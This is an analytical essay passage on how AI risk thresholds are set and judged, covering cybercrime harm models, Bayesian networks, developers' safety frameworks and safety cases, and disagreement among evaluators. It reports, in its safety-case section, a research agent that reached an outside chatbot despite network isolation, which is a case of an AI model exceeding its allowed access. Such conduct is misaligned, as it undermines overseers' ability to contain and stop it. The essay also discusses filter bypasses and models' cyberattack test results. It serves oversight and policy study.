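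5. They ask experts how the quantities would change if attackers had a model that could solve every task up to a certain difficulty. The experts answer alone, discuss their answers and then revise them, giving a best guess and a plausible range each time.
6. A computer draws values at random from those ranges thousands of times and calculates the damage for each draw. The results form a distribution, from which an analyst might conclude that damage has a 90 per cent chance of exceeding $1 billion a year.

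Small changes compound in this calculation. Suppose 100 groups each make five attempts a year, 4 per cent of attempts succeed, and each success costs $2 million. Expected damage is 100 × 5 × 0.04 × $2 million, or $40 million a year. If a model raises the number of groups to 120, the attempts per group to six and the success rate to 6 per cent, expected damage more than doubles to $86.4 million, although none of the three quantities rises by more than half. An evaluator who looked only at the success rate would miss much of the increase.

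To set a threshold from here, a regulator must decide what share of all cyber risk the chosen scenarios represent and give them that share of the overall limit. The regulator can then use the expert answers to roughly estimate which test score would use it up. *A Call for Better Risk Modelling*, a LessWrong post, describes earlier work that used cyber test scores to estimate risk in a similar way, which it credits to Campos (2025). The post calls for researchers to agree on the best methods so that the EU's AI Office can require companies to use them.

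The result depends most on the fifth step, which is also the hardest to check. One scenario can take experts up to a month of part-time work, so Murray and colleagues also tried using language models as simulated experts. The models' estimates closely matched those of only one of two groups of human experts, because the two groups differed from each other. In a check on the base case, the team secretly falsified three of the 12 probabilities it sent to a cybersecurity reviewer, and he objected to all three. This is encouraging, but the check involved one reviewer and quantities for which there is historical evidence, so it doesn't show that experts can tell when a forecast about a future model is wrong.

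Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their method probably underestimates the total when rare, enormous losses dominate, and they would model such losses separately. This is a serious gap for intolerable-risk thresholds, which exist mainly because of such losses. The method also ignores some links between quantities, such as the possibility that more people may try an attack once it becomes likely to succeed. In a comment on *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, a reader asked whether attacks would multiply if they became very profitable, and whether defenders would then spend more to stop them. The respondent conceded the point but doubted that asking experts for the total directly would work better, since experts often interpret even narrow questions differently.

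### The cybercrime calculation

The fullest public attempt to place a company's model on such a scale is *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, by Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026). They want a common minimum for all developers and calculate the harm that a model adds as follows:

added harm = *s* × Σ [(*N*₁ × *P*₁ × *h*₁) − (*N*₀ × *P*₀ × *h*₀)]

For each type of attack, or pathway, *N* is the number of attempts per year, *P* the chance that one succeeds and *h* the harm per success. The quantities marked 1 include AI, and those marked 0 describe the base case. The symbol Σ sums the differences over all pathways. The factor *s* represents the release condition and equals 1 for public access through an online service, less than 1 for restricted access and potentially more than 1 for open weights.

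Anterola and colleagues start their base case from a published estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, which they divide among ten pathways. The largest by volume is the theft of account credentials. Criminals make 80 million attempts a year, 10 per cent succeed, and each success costs $10,000, for a total of $80 billion. They assume that public access to a model as capable as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026, would add 20 per cent more attempts, of which 12 per cent would succeed. The added harm would be 16 million × 0.12 × $10,000, or $19.2 billion.

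In another pathway, criminals make 50,000 ransomware attacks a year on large companies. The model adds 5,000 attempts, of which 60 per cent succeed. Each success costs $4 million, so the added harm is $12 billion. The 60 per cent comes from a test in which Mythos Preview completed a simulated attack on a corporate network in six of ten attempts. Across all ten pathways, the added harm is $67.9 billion a year, about 14 per cent of the base case.

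The paper compares this annual total of $67.9 billion with a benchmark of $1 billion taken from US state laws. To stay below the benchmark, a developer would have to reduce exposure to 1/67.9, or about 1.5 per cent, of what public access allows. The comparison is loose because the laws refer to a single incident, while the annual total is made up largely of small crimes. A model could therefore exceed the benchmark without being able to cause any one disaster on that scale.

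The table shows how the result changes with the release condition and with the low and high ends of the base-case estimate.

| Release condition | Assumed exposure (*s*) | Added harm if base case is $100bn | If $500bn | If $1,000bn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open weights | 2 | $27.2bn | $135.8bn | $271.6bn |
| Public access | 1 | $13.6bn | $67.9bn | $135.8bn |
| Public access with safety filters | 0.45 to 0.60 | $7.9bn | $39.3bn | $78.7bn |
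| Vetted customers | 0.001 to 0.09 | $0.06bn | $0.32bn | $0.63bn |
| Internal use | about 0 | under $0.01bn | under $0.01bn | under $0.01bn |

Only the $500 billion total has an outside source, and its 90 per cent confidence interval runs from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Anterola and colleagues chose the figures for individual pathways so that they would add up to that total. They also assumed the number of extra attempts, most of the new success rates and every value of *s*. They left out the random draws of Murray's sixth step, so their $67.9 billion estimate has no range. They also assumed that existing criminals would not become more successful. If the original 80 million credential attacks also succeeded 12 per cent of the time, that pathway alone would add $35.2 billion instead of $19.2 billion.

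Anterola and colleagues therefore make a strong claim only about public access, where the expected harm stays above $1 billion across the whole range for the base case. The claim also holds with a generous allowance for defence. AI helps people block phishing and common malware, but even if this cancelled all the added harm from low-skilled attackers, $18.25 billion in harm would remain.

The claim holds up well when one input changes at a time, but several changes together can overturn it. The authors' second estimate of the success rate for attacks on large companies, built up from the separate steps of an attack, is 8.4 per cent instead of 60. Combining the lower rate with the lowest base case and complete success against low-skilled attackers reduces the added harm to about $0.55 billion. That combination is extreme, and I do not expect all three assumptions to hold. But the authors discuss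 each of them, and they leave the sevenfold gap between the two success rates unresolved.

A more serious problem with setting a capability threshold this way is that the model's measured ability hardly affects the result. If the model had never completed the simulated attack, the estimated harm would still be about $49.9 billion, because most of it comes from phishing and other simple crimes. A much weaker model would also exceed the benchmark nearly fifty times over. The calculation is far better for comparing ways of releasing a model than for separating dangerous models from ordinary ones. Anterola and colleagues base their proposed trigger on success in the simulated attack, and would keep that trigger even if the dollar figures changed.

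It would also be hard to check the estimate against crime statistics. Murray and colleagues point out that if a risk model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and none appears, its makers should review it. That is an advantage over a prediction of "significant" harm. But a 14 per cent rise could easily go unnoticed when estimates of the existing damage differ by a factor of ten.

### Why the method gives no number for biology

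Anterola and colleagues tried the same formula on biological weapons, with casualties in place of dollars, and stopped before reaching a total. In cybercrime, each term has at least some connection to observed events. But there have been almost no attempts at sophisticated biological attacks, nobody has observed the success rate of a complete attack, and the casualties are hypothetical. Experts can estimate all three, but there is no record to check their estimates against. Murray and colleagues note that the absence of recent attacks sets an upper limit on past risk. This absence can't show us how much risk a new model would add.

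Test scores are also hard to interpret because an attack has several stages. Anterola and colleagues divide an attack into six, from planning to evading detection, and multiply the chances of success at each. If the chance of success at the planning stage is already 80 per cent, even a perfect assistant can raise it only to 100 per cent, which increases the chance that the whole attack succeeds by a quarter. If the chance at a later, practical stage is 2 per cent, raising it to 4 per cent doubles the overall chance. Current models have made their largest measured gains in planning and knowledge, where improvement now matters least, while the practical stages are much harder to test.

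This is only partly reassuring, because some stages allow several routes. An attacker who fails at one can try another, so treating each stage as a single obstacle underestimates the risk. Laboratory automation and specialised design software may also be lowering practical barriers. Anterola and colleagues found no test that covers the whole process, is still hard for the best models and has been validated by more than one organisation. They describe a threshold that evaluators could apply once experts have estimated AI's effect at each difficult stage. For example, crossing it might require that the chance of a complete attack at least doubles under a cautious reading of the simulations.

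The method therefore fails where the case for a threshold is strongest. It is still useful for biology, because it shows that evidence about practical work would add a great deal and another quiz about biological knowledge would add little. For AI that automates AI research, Anterola and colleagues abandon expected harm and propose a threshold based on how fast models improve, because there is no single path from that ability to a harm.

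### Combining uncertain evidence in a network

The Berkeley group's Bayesian networks are another way to build a risk model from weak evidence. In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) use phishing as their case study. They start from a threshold that a model crosses if it changes attackers' methods faster than defences can keep up, or alters the threat rapidly or dramatically, and break that threshold down into quantities that someone might measure.

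Each quantity becomes a node with several possible states. For example, the increase in phishing due to AI is a node with four states. Arrows connect it to the factors that affect it, such as the availability of AI tools for attackers and the quality of phishing detection. Analysts specify how likely each state is for every combination of those factors. When new evidence changes the probabilities at one node, the software recalculates the others.

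The evidence on phishing varies in kind and quality. One experiment isolated the effect of AI, though outside real crime. A system that automated both the research on targets and the messages persuaded 54 per cent of recipients to click, as many as human experts did, compared with 12 per cent for traditional phishing. An industry group's count of real phishing attacks rose from about 275,000 in the second quarter of 2020 to about 1.13 million in the same quarter of 2025. That count doesn't isolate the effect of AI, and part of the rise may have come before capable chatbots existed.

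A Bayesian network weights such findings by how much they should change an analyst's mind. Suppose analysts start with a 30 per cent probability that AI has made real phishing much more successful, or odds of 30 to 70. They judge the experimental result to be twice as likely if this is true as if it is false, so the odds become 60 to 70, a probability of 46 per cent. They then learn that victims' reported losses have barely changed, which they consider half as likely if AI has had a large effect as if it has not. The odds return to 30 to 70. Anyone who disagrees can point to the exact judgement they would change.

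Analysts can include expert opinion in the same calculation by treating it as a small set of data. If experts put a success rate at 20 per cent and analysts give that opinion the weight of ten cases, it counts as two successes in ten. If 12 of 30 observed attacks then succeed, the combined figure is 14 in 40, or 35 per cent. The experts' initial guess matters less as observations accumulate, but without any observations the estimate depends entirely on that guess.

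The network can also give a false impression of how much evidence exists. If the analysts in the example counted a second experiment as independent when it reused the first one's method, their probability would rise from 46 to 63 per cent with little new information. Jackson and colleagues also warn of biased sources, because security companies may exaggerate phishing to sell protection against it. The number of judgements also grows quickly with the number of states and influences. A node with four states and three influences, each also with four states, has 64 combinations and needs 192 separate probabilities.

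A standard network also contains no loops, so it can't directly represent attackers and defenders responding to each other. Jackson and colleagues still prefer networks to fixed cutoffs because analysts can update them, and because researchers have used them for rare accidents such as ship collisions.

The network's final node might have the states low, medium, high and intolerable, and the calculation could then give a 20 per cent probability that the risk is intolerable. This can make the argument about a threshold more orderly, but someone must still decide what "intolerable" means and whether 20 per cent is enough to stop a release. Jackson and colleagues accept this, calling the definition of intolerable risk "a societal, not statistical, challenge".

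### Precise figures and hidden guesses

The main objection to all these methods is that a precise figure can hide guesswork. A regulator who reads that a model adds $67.9 billion of harm may not realise that the researchers who made the estimate chose most of the inputs. Participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop worried that adding detail to a risk model can make this worse, giving "a false sense of accuracy" when the data are poor. Adding inputs also increases the number of pairs that might be related, from ten pairs with five uncertain inputs to 45 with ten. Most modellers assume that the inputs are independent, which is rarely justified.

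Sometimes it isn't clear whether an estimate is too high or too low. Workshop participants thought many risk models give a lower bound, because they include only some of the ways harm could happen. A lower bound is a poor basis for a safety threshold, which should be based on something closer to the worst case. Anterola and colleagues call their cybercrime figure an upper bound because it leaves out AI's help to defenders, but they also say it may underestimate how many attacks autonomous systems could launch.

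Supporters of quantitative estimates reply that companies already make such guesses. When a company declares its safeguards sufficient, it is implicitly judging how likely and severe the remaining harm is. *Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management*, another online post, argues that leaving these judgements unstated is "much worse" than writing them down. A written estimate at least lets outsiders see and challenge its assumptions.

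I find this reply convincing as an argument for publishing estimates. Readers can see that a weak model would also exceed the $1 billion benchmark only because Anterola and colleagues published their inputs. Nobody could have found the same problem in a company's statement that its model poses "acceptable" risk. But the reply does not show that an estimate should decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. A published guess can also persuade people who never look at its inputs. A company could cite the $0.32 billion estimate for vetted customers as proof that its release is safe, although no one has measured the exposure figures behind it.

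Jackson and colleagues propose that several teams build models on different assumptions. Confidence should increase in the results that agree, and regulators can learn from the differences which assumption matters most. For example, two teams might disagree widely about the damage but agree that checking customers' identities prevents more of it than filtering answers. A regulator could act on that agreement without accepting either team's estimate of the damage.

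The same approach suggests how much weight to give an estimate near a threshold. If every plausible set of inputs puts the harm far above the limit, a regulator has good grounds to demand stronger safeguards, even without knowing the exact amount. If doubling one unmeasured input would move the estimate across the limit, the regulator can use it to decide what to measure next, but not to justify a release. No defensible estimate of total harm exists yet for biological weapons, so evaluators have to judge the evidence about each model without one.

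## The case for case-by-case judgement over fixed tests

Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI all publish capability thresholds, but none of them relies on a preset test score alone to decide whether a model has crossed one. Their staff weigh test results, expert opinion and experience of using the model, then argue for a conclusion.

Developers don't reject thresholds altogether. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that these three companies founded with Microsoft, warns in *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) that safety decisions "may become more ad hoc" if nobody sets thresholds in advance. It calls capability thresholds an "effective compromise" between compute and risk thresholds. But it expects a threshold mainly to indicate when a model needs closer inspection, and it leaves open how to determine whether a model has crossed one.

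### Why developers stopped relying on preset tests

Anthropic gave up prespecified evaluations in October 2024 and asked its staff to make an "affirmative case" that a model was far enough from each threshold. The company explains in the changelog of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that predefined tests may miss emerging risks or be stricter than the real danger warrants. Its most accurate tests also changed too often for advance board approval to be practical.

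Tests also saturate when models score so close to the maximum that the results no longer distinguish them. Suppose the cutoff on a biology quiz is 80, and three successive models score 93, 95 and 96. All three exceed the cutoff, but the scores don't show whether the third model is much more dangerous than the first. Anthropic described a related difficulty in February 2026, when it had to decide whether Claude Opus 4.6 had crossed a threshold for automating AI research. It wrote that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It concluded that the model had not crossed the threshold, but still published a report on the risk of sabotage to avoid relying on those assessments alone.

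A fixed threshold can trigger safeguards for harmless models. Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, required stronger safeguards for any model that could copy itself and adapt without human help. The company later said it had chosen this threshold so that it would have one in place while it learned more about the threats. By October 2024 it believed that the ability, at the level it had first considered, did not require those safeguards, and it turned the threshold into a "checkpoint" that prompts further testing. Raman and colleagues could fairly cite this as a success for provisional thresholds. But a company that strictly followed the original wording would have spent money and time on safeguards that Anthropic came to believe were unnecessary.

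Fixed thresholds can also miss dangerous models. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) added "tracked capability levels" below its existing "critical" ones, because a model could pose significant risks before it reached a critical level. One of the new levels covers models that help groups with few or moderate resources carry out chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks that would cause significant but not severe harm. Such a model would have crossed no threshold under the previous version.

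### How a safety case works

Developers prefer a safety case to a preset score. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, with an overall claim broken into smaller ones, each supported by evidence. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, note that a developer can typically argue that a model lacks the ability to do a given harm, that safeguards would prevent it, or that the model is unlikely to attempt it.

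For example, a company might claim that it can safely offer a model to the public because its filters block nearly all requests for help with weapons and its staff quickly find and ban users who get past them. Reviewers can challenge each claim separately. If testers take only an afternoon to find a wording that gets past the filters, the argument depends on how fast the staff react, and the company has to produce evidence of that. Reviewers could not use a single score for the model's knowledge of biology to identify which safeguard had failed.

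OpenAI adopted the idea in stages during 2026. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, argued that developers should have to write structured safety documents, ideally full safety cases, before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because new and complex behaviour at each level of ability makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

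OpenAI made safety cases part of its procedure in *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November. It now reviews a model before it moves from research to staff use, and again before public release. According to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), reviewers examine both the model and its safeguards, and OpenAI may stop training or withhold a release if the evidence falls short.

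The argument that a model is safe has to change at each stage. During research, OpenAI does not yet trust a model's good behaviour to prevent harm, so it isolates the model and monitors it. When employees use the model for everyday work, they give it access to the internet, internal messages and source code, so isolation protects the company much less and the argument depends more on how the model behaved in tests. Before a public release, OpenAI must also consider users who want the model to do harm, and it brings in outside testers for its most capable models.

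An incident in September 2026 shows what case-by-case judgement can pick up. OpenAI had cut its research systems off from the internet, but an agent working on a search exercise sent questions to an outside chatbot through a misconfigured address service. A test of the model's abilities alone would not have revealed the faulty setting. Monitoring software detected the activity within 15 minutes and a person began to investigate three minutes later, but OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop the job. In a safety case for that training run, the claim that the model could not get out would have failed, the claim that someone would notice would have held, and the claim that staff could stop the model quickly would have looked weak. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October and added two independent layers of blocking. It can now cut off a research model's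 output within 35 seconds of an order.

Judgement can also make a company stricter. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that OpenAI decided in September not to release GPT-6.1 Astra on safety grounds. This is evidence against the suspicion that companies use judgement only to approve models. But if a company doesn't publish its standard, outsiders cannot tell how far short the model fell or whether the next model has to meet the same standard.

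### The frameworks at the end of 2026

All three companies set thresholds in advance and use judgement to decide what follows. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) has two levels, High and Critical. The table compares what each company requires.

| Company | Latest framework | What must follow when a model crosses a threshold | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | July 2026 | Planned protections and a published analysis of the remaining risk; a "strong argument" for safety is a recommendation to the industry | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
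| Google DeepMind | April 2026 | Evidence that safeguards have reduced the remaining risk to "an acceptable level", plus a safety case at critical levels | "The appropriate governance function" |
| OpenAI | April 2025; a new version was in preparation in August 2026 | Safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk, before release at High and also during development at Critical | Leadership, advised by an internal safety group |

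Anthropic changed its framework the most. In the first version, it promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level (GovAI, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*). The February 2026 rewrite replaced fixed lists of future safeguards, which Anthropic had found "overly rigid", with arguments about risk and a risk report every three to six months. Anthropic still says it may pause, and promises to in certain situations that depend on what its competitors are doing. The rewrite also dropped cyberattacks as a category. Anterola and colleagues point out that Anthropic had earlier put off defining a cyber threshold, then removed the category without resolving the matter. The company still tests for these abilities, but its policy does not require it to add safeguards, whatever the results.

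OpenAI kept its cyber thresholds and had to use them. A model meets the Critical threshold if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported that preliminary evidence suggested the company's coming model Astra might meet this description. Two weeks later, after more tests, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* that it did. The threshold contains no score, and "many" is open to interpretation, yet OpenAI reached a verdict that required stronger safeguards. By then it was also revising the framework itself, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

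Google DeepMind's method is the closest to a compromise between fixed tests and judgement. When a model sets off one of the company's early-warning alerts, experts assess how close it is to the critical level and decide on a response. They may also decide that the model is still far from that level and move the alert threshold. This makes sense if the alert was badly calibrated, but a company could also move the threshold to avoid an inconvenient result. Outsiders would need to see the experts' reasons to tell the difference.

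When judging whether the remaining risk is acceptable, Google DeepMind may also consider under the same framework whether rivals already offer equally capable models with weaker safeguards, since its own release would then add little risk. Raman and colleagues warned against this comparison with other risky models. Anthropic allows a similar argument, but its board and the trust that helps choose its directors must explicitly approve any risk report in which the argument plays a major role. An outside review, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomes the tracked levels but finds that Google DeepMind still relies on its own judgement with little external accountability.

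### Claude Opus 4.7 and two weapons thresholds

Anthropic's thresholds for chemical and biological weapons are a closer test of the argument against fixed lines. The lower threshold covers known types of weapon in the hands of people with basic technical training, and the upper one covers novel weapons. In version 3.2 of its policy, from late April 2026, Anthropic did not name in advance the evaluations that would show a model had crossed either threshold, and it still doesn't. Instead, it asks for a persuasive argument that using or stealing the model will not make attackers significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe.

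An argument about the remaining risk takes safeguards into account, so a company can make it without first determining what the model can do. That is useful because Anthropic was struggling to determine this. Its system card for Claude Opus 4.7, published with the model in April 2026, reports the model's test results. In it, the company said it was hard to be confident whether a model passed the lower threshold, and that many models would pass the upper threshold if it were read literally.

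The two admissions describe different problems. If a threshold catches many models that its authors do not consider dangerous, its wording does not match what they meant. Phrases such as "significantly help", which the lower threshold still contains, make this mistake easy. A model that saves a skilled team two months of reading has helped it significantly, even if the team would have succeeded without the model.

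Anthropic rewrote the upper threshold on 26 May to "better track the threat model of concern". A model now crosses it if a well-resourced team could use the model in place of a world-leading specialist, of whom there are perhaps hundreds, to design and deploy a new weapon from start to finish. Anthropic describes the team as having millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top international programmes. The weapon must be able to cause harm comparable to COVID-19 or worse. Evaluators now know much better what to look for, so the earlier text was a problem at least partly because it was badly drafted. The new threshold will still be hard to test, because nobody can responsibly run the whole project and few specialists are available for comparison.

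The lower threshold is also vague, but clearer wording would not be enough. Suppose Anthropic replaced "significantly help" with a 25-point rise in the rate at which beginners complete a dangerous laboratory procedure. Evaluators would then agree on what they needed to know, but they could still estimate it only from safer substitute tasks. A safety case has to draw on the same tasks. Those writing it can use judgement to combine the results with other evidence, such as what people do with the model after release, but they would still lack direct observations of beginners attempting the dangerous procedure.

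One way to tell whether a threshold is unclear or the evidence is insufficient is to imagine evaluators who know everything about a model and what people could do with it. If they would still disagree about whether it had crossed the threshold, the wording is at fault; otherwise, the evidence is. By this standard, the Opus 4.7 card is a good reason to redraft one threshold and collect better evidence for the other, but a weak reason to give up fixed thresholds.

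Even a numerical threshold can still be hard to word clearly, as Anthropic found with its threshold for automated AI research. A company's models can cross it if the pace of AI progress doubles, plausibly in large part because of automation. In April 2026 Anthropic had to explain that it meant a doubling of the pace of progress, not of researchers' productivity. If a combined measure of computing power and efficiency normally grows ninefold in a year, doubling the pace means two years' growth in one, or 9 × 9 = 81-fold.

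In July Anthropic dealt with another ambiguity in the threshold. If AI progress would otherwise have slowed to half its usual pace, AI tools that brought it back to normal would have doubled the pace without any visible acceleration. Anthropic decided that this would not count, because it wants to detect the start of a process in which AI rapidly improves itself. It admitted that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". Still, each revision answered a specific question that a reader could check, which would have been impossible if the threshold had been only "dangerous acceleration".

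It is awkward for a company to revise a threshold that existing models would cross if people read it literally. Even if Anthropic was right about what it had meant, it benefited from the change. A company could reduce suspicion by publishing its verdict under both the old and new wording, and by asking someone outside the company to confirm that the new text still covers the original danger. Anthropic does publish its changes with brief reasons, and its board approves them after consulting the trust.

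### How an outside study scored the frameworks

In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues, mostly at SaferAI, set out to measure the leeway in these documents. They scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it governs its own decisions. For each of the 780 scores, the team published the passage they relied on, their reasoning and a suggested improvement.

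The overall scores ranged from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 per cent. All 12 companies scored below 25 per cent on defining their risk tolerance, the maximum likelihood and severity of harm they will accept. Many thresholds relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition. Most companies wrote that they "may consider" major steps such as pausing development, or would take them "as appropriate".

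Stelling and colleagues also found that some revisions had made commitments weaker or less specific without a clear justification. If a company doesn't explain its changes, they argue, outsiders can't easily tell whether it has learned something or lowered its standards. Anthropic did explain a change in May 2025, when it narrowed one of its security standards so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. In its changelog, the company reasoned that few employees could steal a model, and that the weapons threat came mainly from large numbers of outside users defeating the safeguards. Because Anthropic published this reasoning, readers can dispute it, but the commitment still became weaker.

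The study's benchmark favours numerical thresholds. SaferAI also developed the six-step method for turning test scores into expected damage, and a company that doubts such estimates will lose marks for having no numerical tolerance. But the scorers also looked for measurable conditions stated in words, and seldom found them. They acknowledge that their scoring involved subjective judgement and that they assessed companies' promises, which may differ from what the companies do.

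The developers reply to much of this in their documents. Google DeepMind writes that the science of AI risk assessment is still developing, so its assessments "will often involve some level of subjective analysis". Anthropic argues that detailed testing methods become outdated as research advances, and it hopes to make its recommendations more specific over time. It also agrees that companies should not be the final judges of their own arguments. It says third parties would ideally decide which developers must make a safety argument and whether each argument is good enough.

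Stelling and colleagues partly accept this defence, since low scores may be natural in such a young field. But they also calculated that a company copying the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54 per cent, three times the median. The gap was widest in governance, where the best practices together would earn 75 per cent and the median company earned 20. In risk analysis the figures were 39 and 17. Immature science can explain why nobody has a good estimate of biological risk, but a company doesn't need new science to appoint a risk officer or specify who can stop a release.

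The ratings predate the rewrites of 2026, and the Future of Life Institute has since graded companies' safety practices more broadly. In July 2026 it again ranked Anthropic first overall, partly for its comparatively established framework, but put OpenAI ahead on risk assessment because it runs a wider range of tests and works with outside testers. It gave xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failing grades. Any case for trusting developers' judgement must also cover these three companies, and it is much weaker for them than for the leaders.

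On 30 November 2026, OpenAI proposed that developers agree on a series of thresholds and prove at each one that their safeguards are adequate before going further. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), the first check would concern how well people can monitor a model, and developers would determine when to run it partly by measuring how well the model predicts text. OpenAI has not specified the first cutoff or what evidence would pass the check. Even if developers agreed on the cutoff, they could still disagree about whether a particular model had passed.

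## Whether independent evaluators would reach the same verdict

In early November 2026, days before Anthropic declared that it had met its threshold for automated AI research, three well-informed parties gave different answers on whether it had done so. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that Anthropic must observe or expect a doubling of the rate of progress, plausibly caused by automation, relative to the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. Anthropic wrote in a stock market filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. METR, which had access to internal data, thought it plausible that the July models had already crossed it. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in its assessment and saw only the published findings, concluded that Anthropic had crossed it.

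Timing explains part of the difference, since METR judged July's models and Cotra judged progress up to October. The rest has several causes, and better drafting can remove only some of them.

### Where the disagreement comes from

Some of the disagreement among evaluators comes from vague words. "Observe or expect" allows one evaluator to wait for a measured doubling while another counts a forecast. "Plausibly" doesn't specify how likely it must be that automation is the cause. Anthropic could fix both in a sentence, for example by counting only measured progress over the past six months and requiring at least an even chance that automation caused most of the acceleration. Evaluators would still have to estimate that chance, but they would all be estimating the same thing.

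Evaluators could also disagree about the base case, because they must choose which earlier period had the "fastest sustained rate". Suppose a company's models gained 12 points on an ability index in one year and 16 in the next. If they now gain 28 points a year, progress has more than doubled compared with the first year but not with the second. Accounts of METR's comparison also differ on the earlier period. Cotra gives it as the preceding 12 months, while Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives it as March 2024 to October 2025. A threshold that specified the dates, or a number of points per year, would end this kind of disagreement.

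Unequal access to evidence is harder to fix by redrafting the threshold. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help rival developers. Mowshowitz points out that an outsider who knew only the public models could argue that Claude Mythos was a single jump in an otherwise steady trend. Including the unreleased models undermines that argument and raises the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 times to about 1.9 times.

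A threshold could at least specify what an evaluator must see before giving a verdict. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose four levels of assurance to show how much an auditor was able to check. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the highest, they could rule out significant deception by the company, but nobody can yet audit at either of the top two levels. Brundage and colleagues also note that developers who share confidential information usually do so under individual contracts and can influence an assessment's timing, scope and publication.

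Better access would not guarantee agreement, because evaluators also combine evidence differently. METR writes that much of what it saw at Anthropic had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine the evidence. Its central estimate was that the pace of progress had roughly doubled, but Mowshowitz gives the range as about 1.3 to 3 times. An evaluator who uses the central estimate would conclude that progress has reached the threshold, while one who requires the whole range to be above two would conclude that this has not yet been shown. The threshold could specify which rule to use, but it could less easily specify how much weight to give staff interviews relative to benchmark scores. Evaluators also start from different expectations. According to Mowshowitz, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up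 of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

Evaluators who run their own tests elicit models' capabilities differently. CyberGym, for example, has 1,507 tasks in which a model must show that it can exploit a real software flaw. Anterola and colleagues reported a best success rate of about 20 per cent on the full set, while OpenAI reported 81.8 per cent for GPT-5.5 on a subset with its own test set-up. The models and tasks also differ, so elicitation explains only part of the gap, and how much is unknown. Still, two evaluators could both report using CyberGym after running very different tests. Specifying the tasks, tools and computing budget in the threshold can prevent this.

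Even evaluators who follow identical instructions can differ by chance, especially when their verdict depends on a handful of runs.

### Two models on one simulated network

The clearest example is "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a corporate network. The UK's AI Security Institute designed it with 32 steps, from scouting the network to taking it over completely, and estimates that it would take people 20 hours.

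Anterola and colleagues use it to compare two models from April 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the whole attack in two of ten runs, and they credit Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview with six. But the version of Mythos Preview that AISI tested in April completed the attack in only three. The six came from a newer version that AISI reported on in May, according to both Shah (2026), *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, and The Decoder. GPT-5.5 and the April version of Mythos Preview were therefore one successful run apart, and both averaged 22 steps.

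The table shows how recently models gained this ability. The evaluators allowed each run, except those of GPT-4o, up to 100 million tokens (the words or parts of words that a model reads and writes).

| Model | Released | Average steps completed (of 32) | Full completions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | August 2024 | 1.7, with 10 million tokens | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 11 | 0 of 15 |
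| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 16 | 0 of 10 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | February 2026 | about 11 | 0 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 22 | 2 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version | April 2026 | 22 | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | results in May 2026 | – | 6 of 10 |

OpenAI's and Anthropic's policies led to different results. OpenAI classified GPT-5.5 as High for cyber risk, added safeguards and set up a programme of vetted access. Anthropic had dropped cyberattacks from its policy in February, so no cyber score could have triggered action under it. Google DeepMind's threshold might have led to a third outcome, because it depends on how much harm a model adds, while OpenAI's depends on what the model can do.

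The April results are good evidence that companies can treat similar models differently under their own rules, but not that evaluators disagree, because nobody applied the same rule to both models. Anthropic also acted cautiously without a threshold when it gave Mythos Preview only to selected partners because it considered the model too powerful for general release. Outsiders had no written commitment to check that decision against.

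Even the later result of six successes in ten runs would not show that Mythos Preview was better than GPT-5.5, which succeeded in two of ten. If the eight successes were spread at random over the 20 runs, the split between the models would be at least this uneven about one time in six.

### A common trigger and its flaw

Anterola and colleagues propose that every developer strengthen its safeguards once a model completes the full attack in any run. Evaluators would allow 100 million tokens per run, use a fixed test set-up and announce the number of runs beforehand. Both April models would have crossed this threshold. No model released before 2026 had completed the attack, so the authors treat the first completion as a real change in ability. They think this threshold would be harder to dispute than a cutoff such as a 5 per cent success rate, which someone would have to defend.

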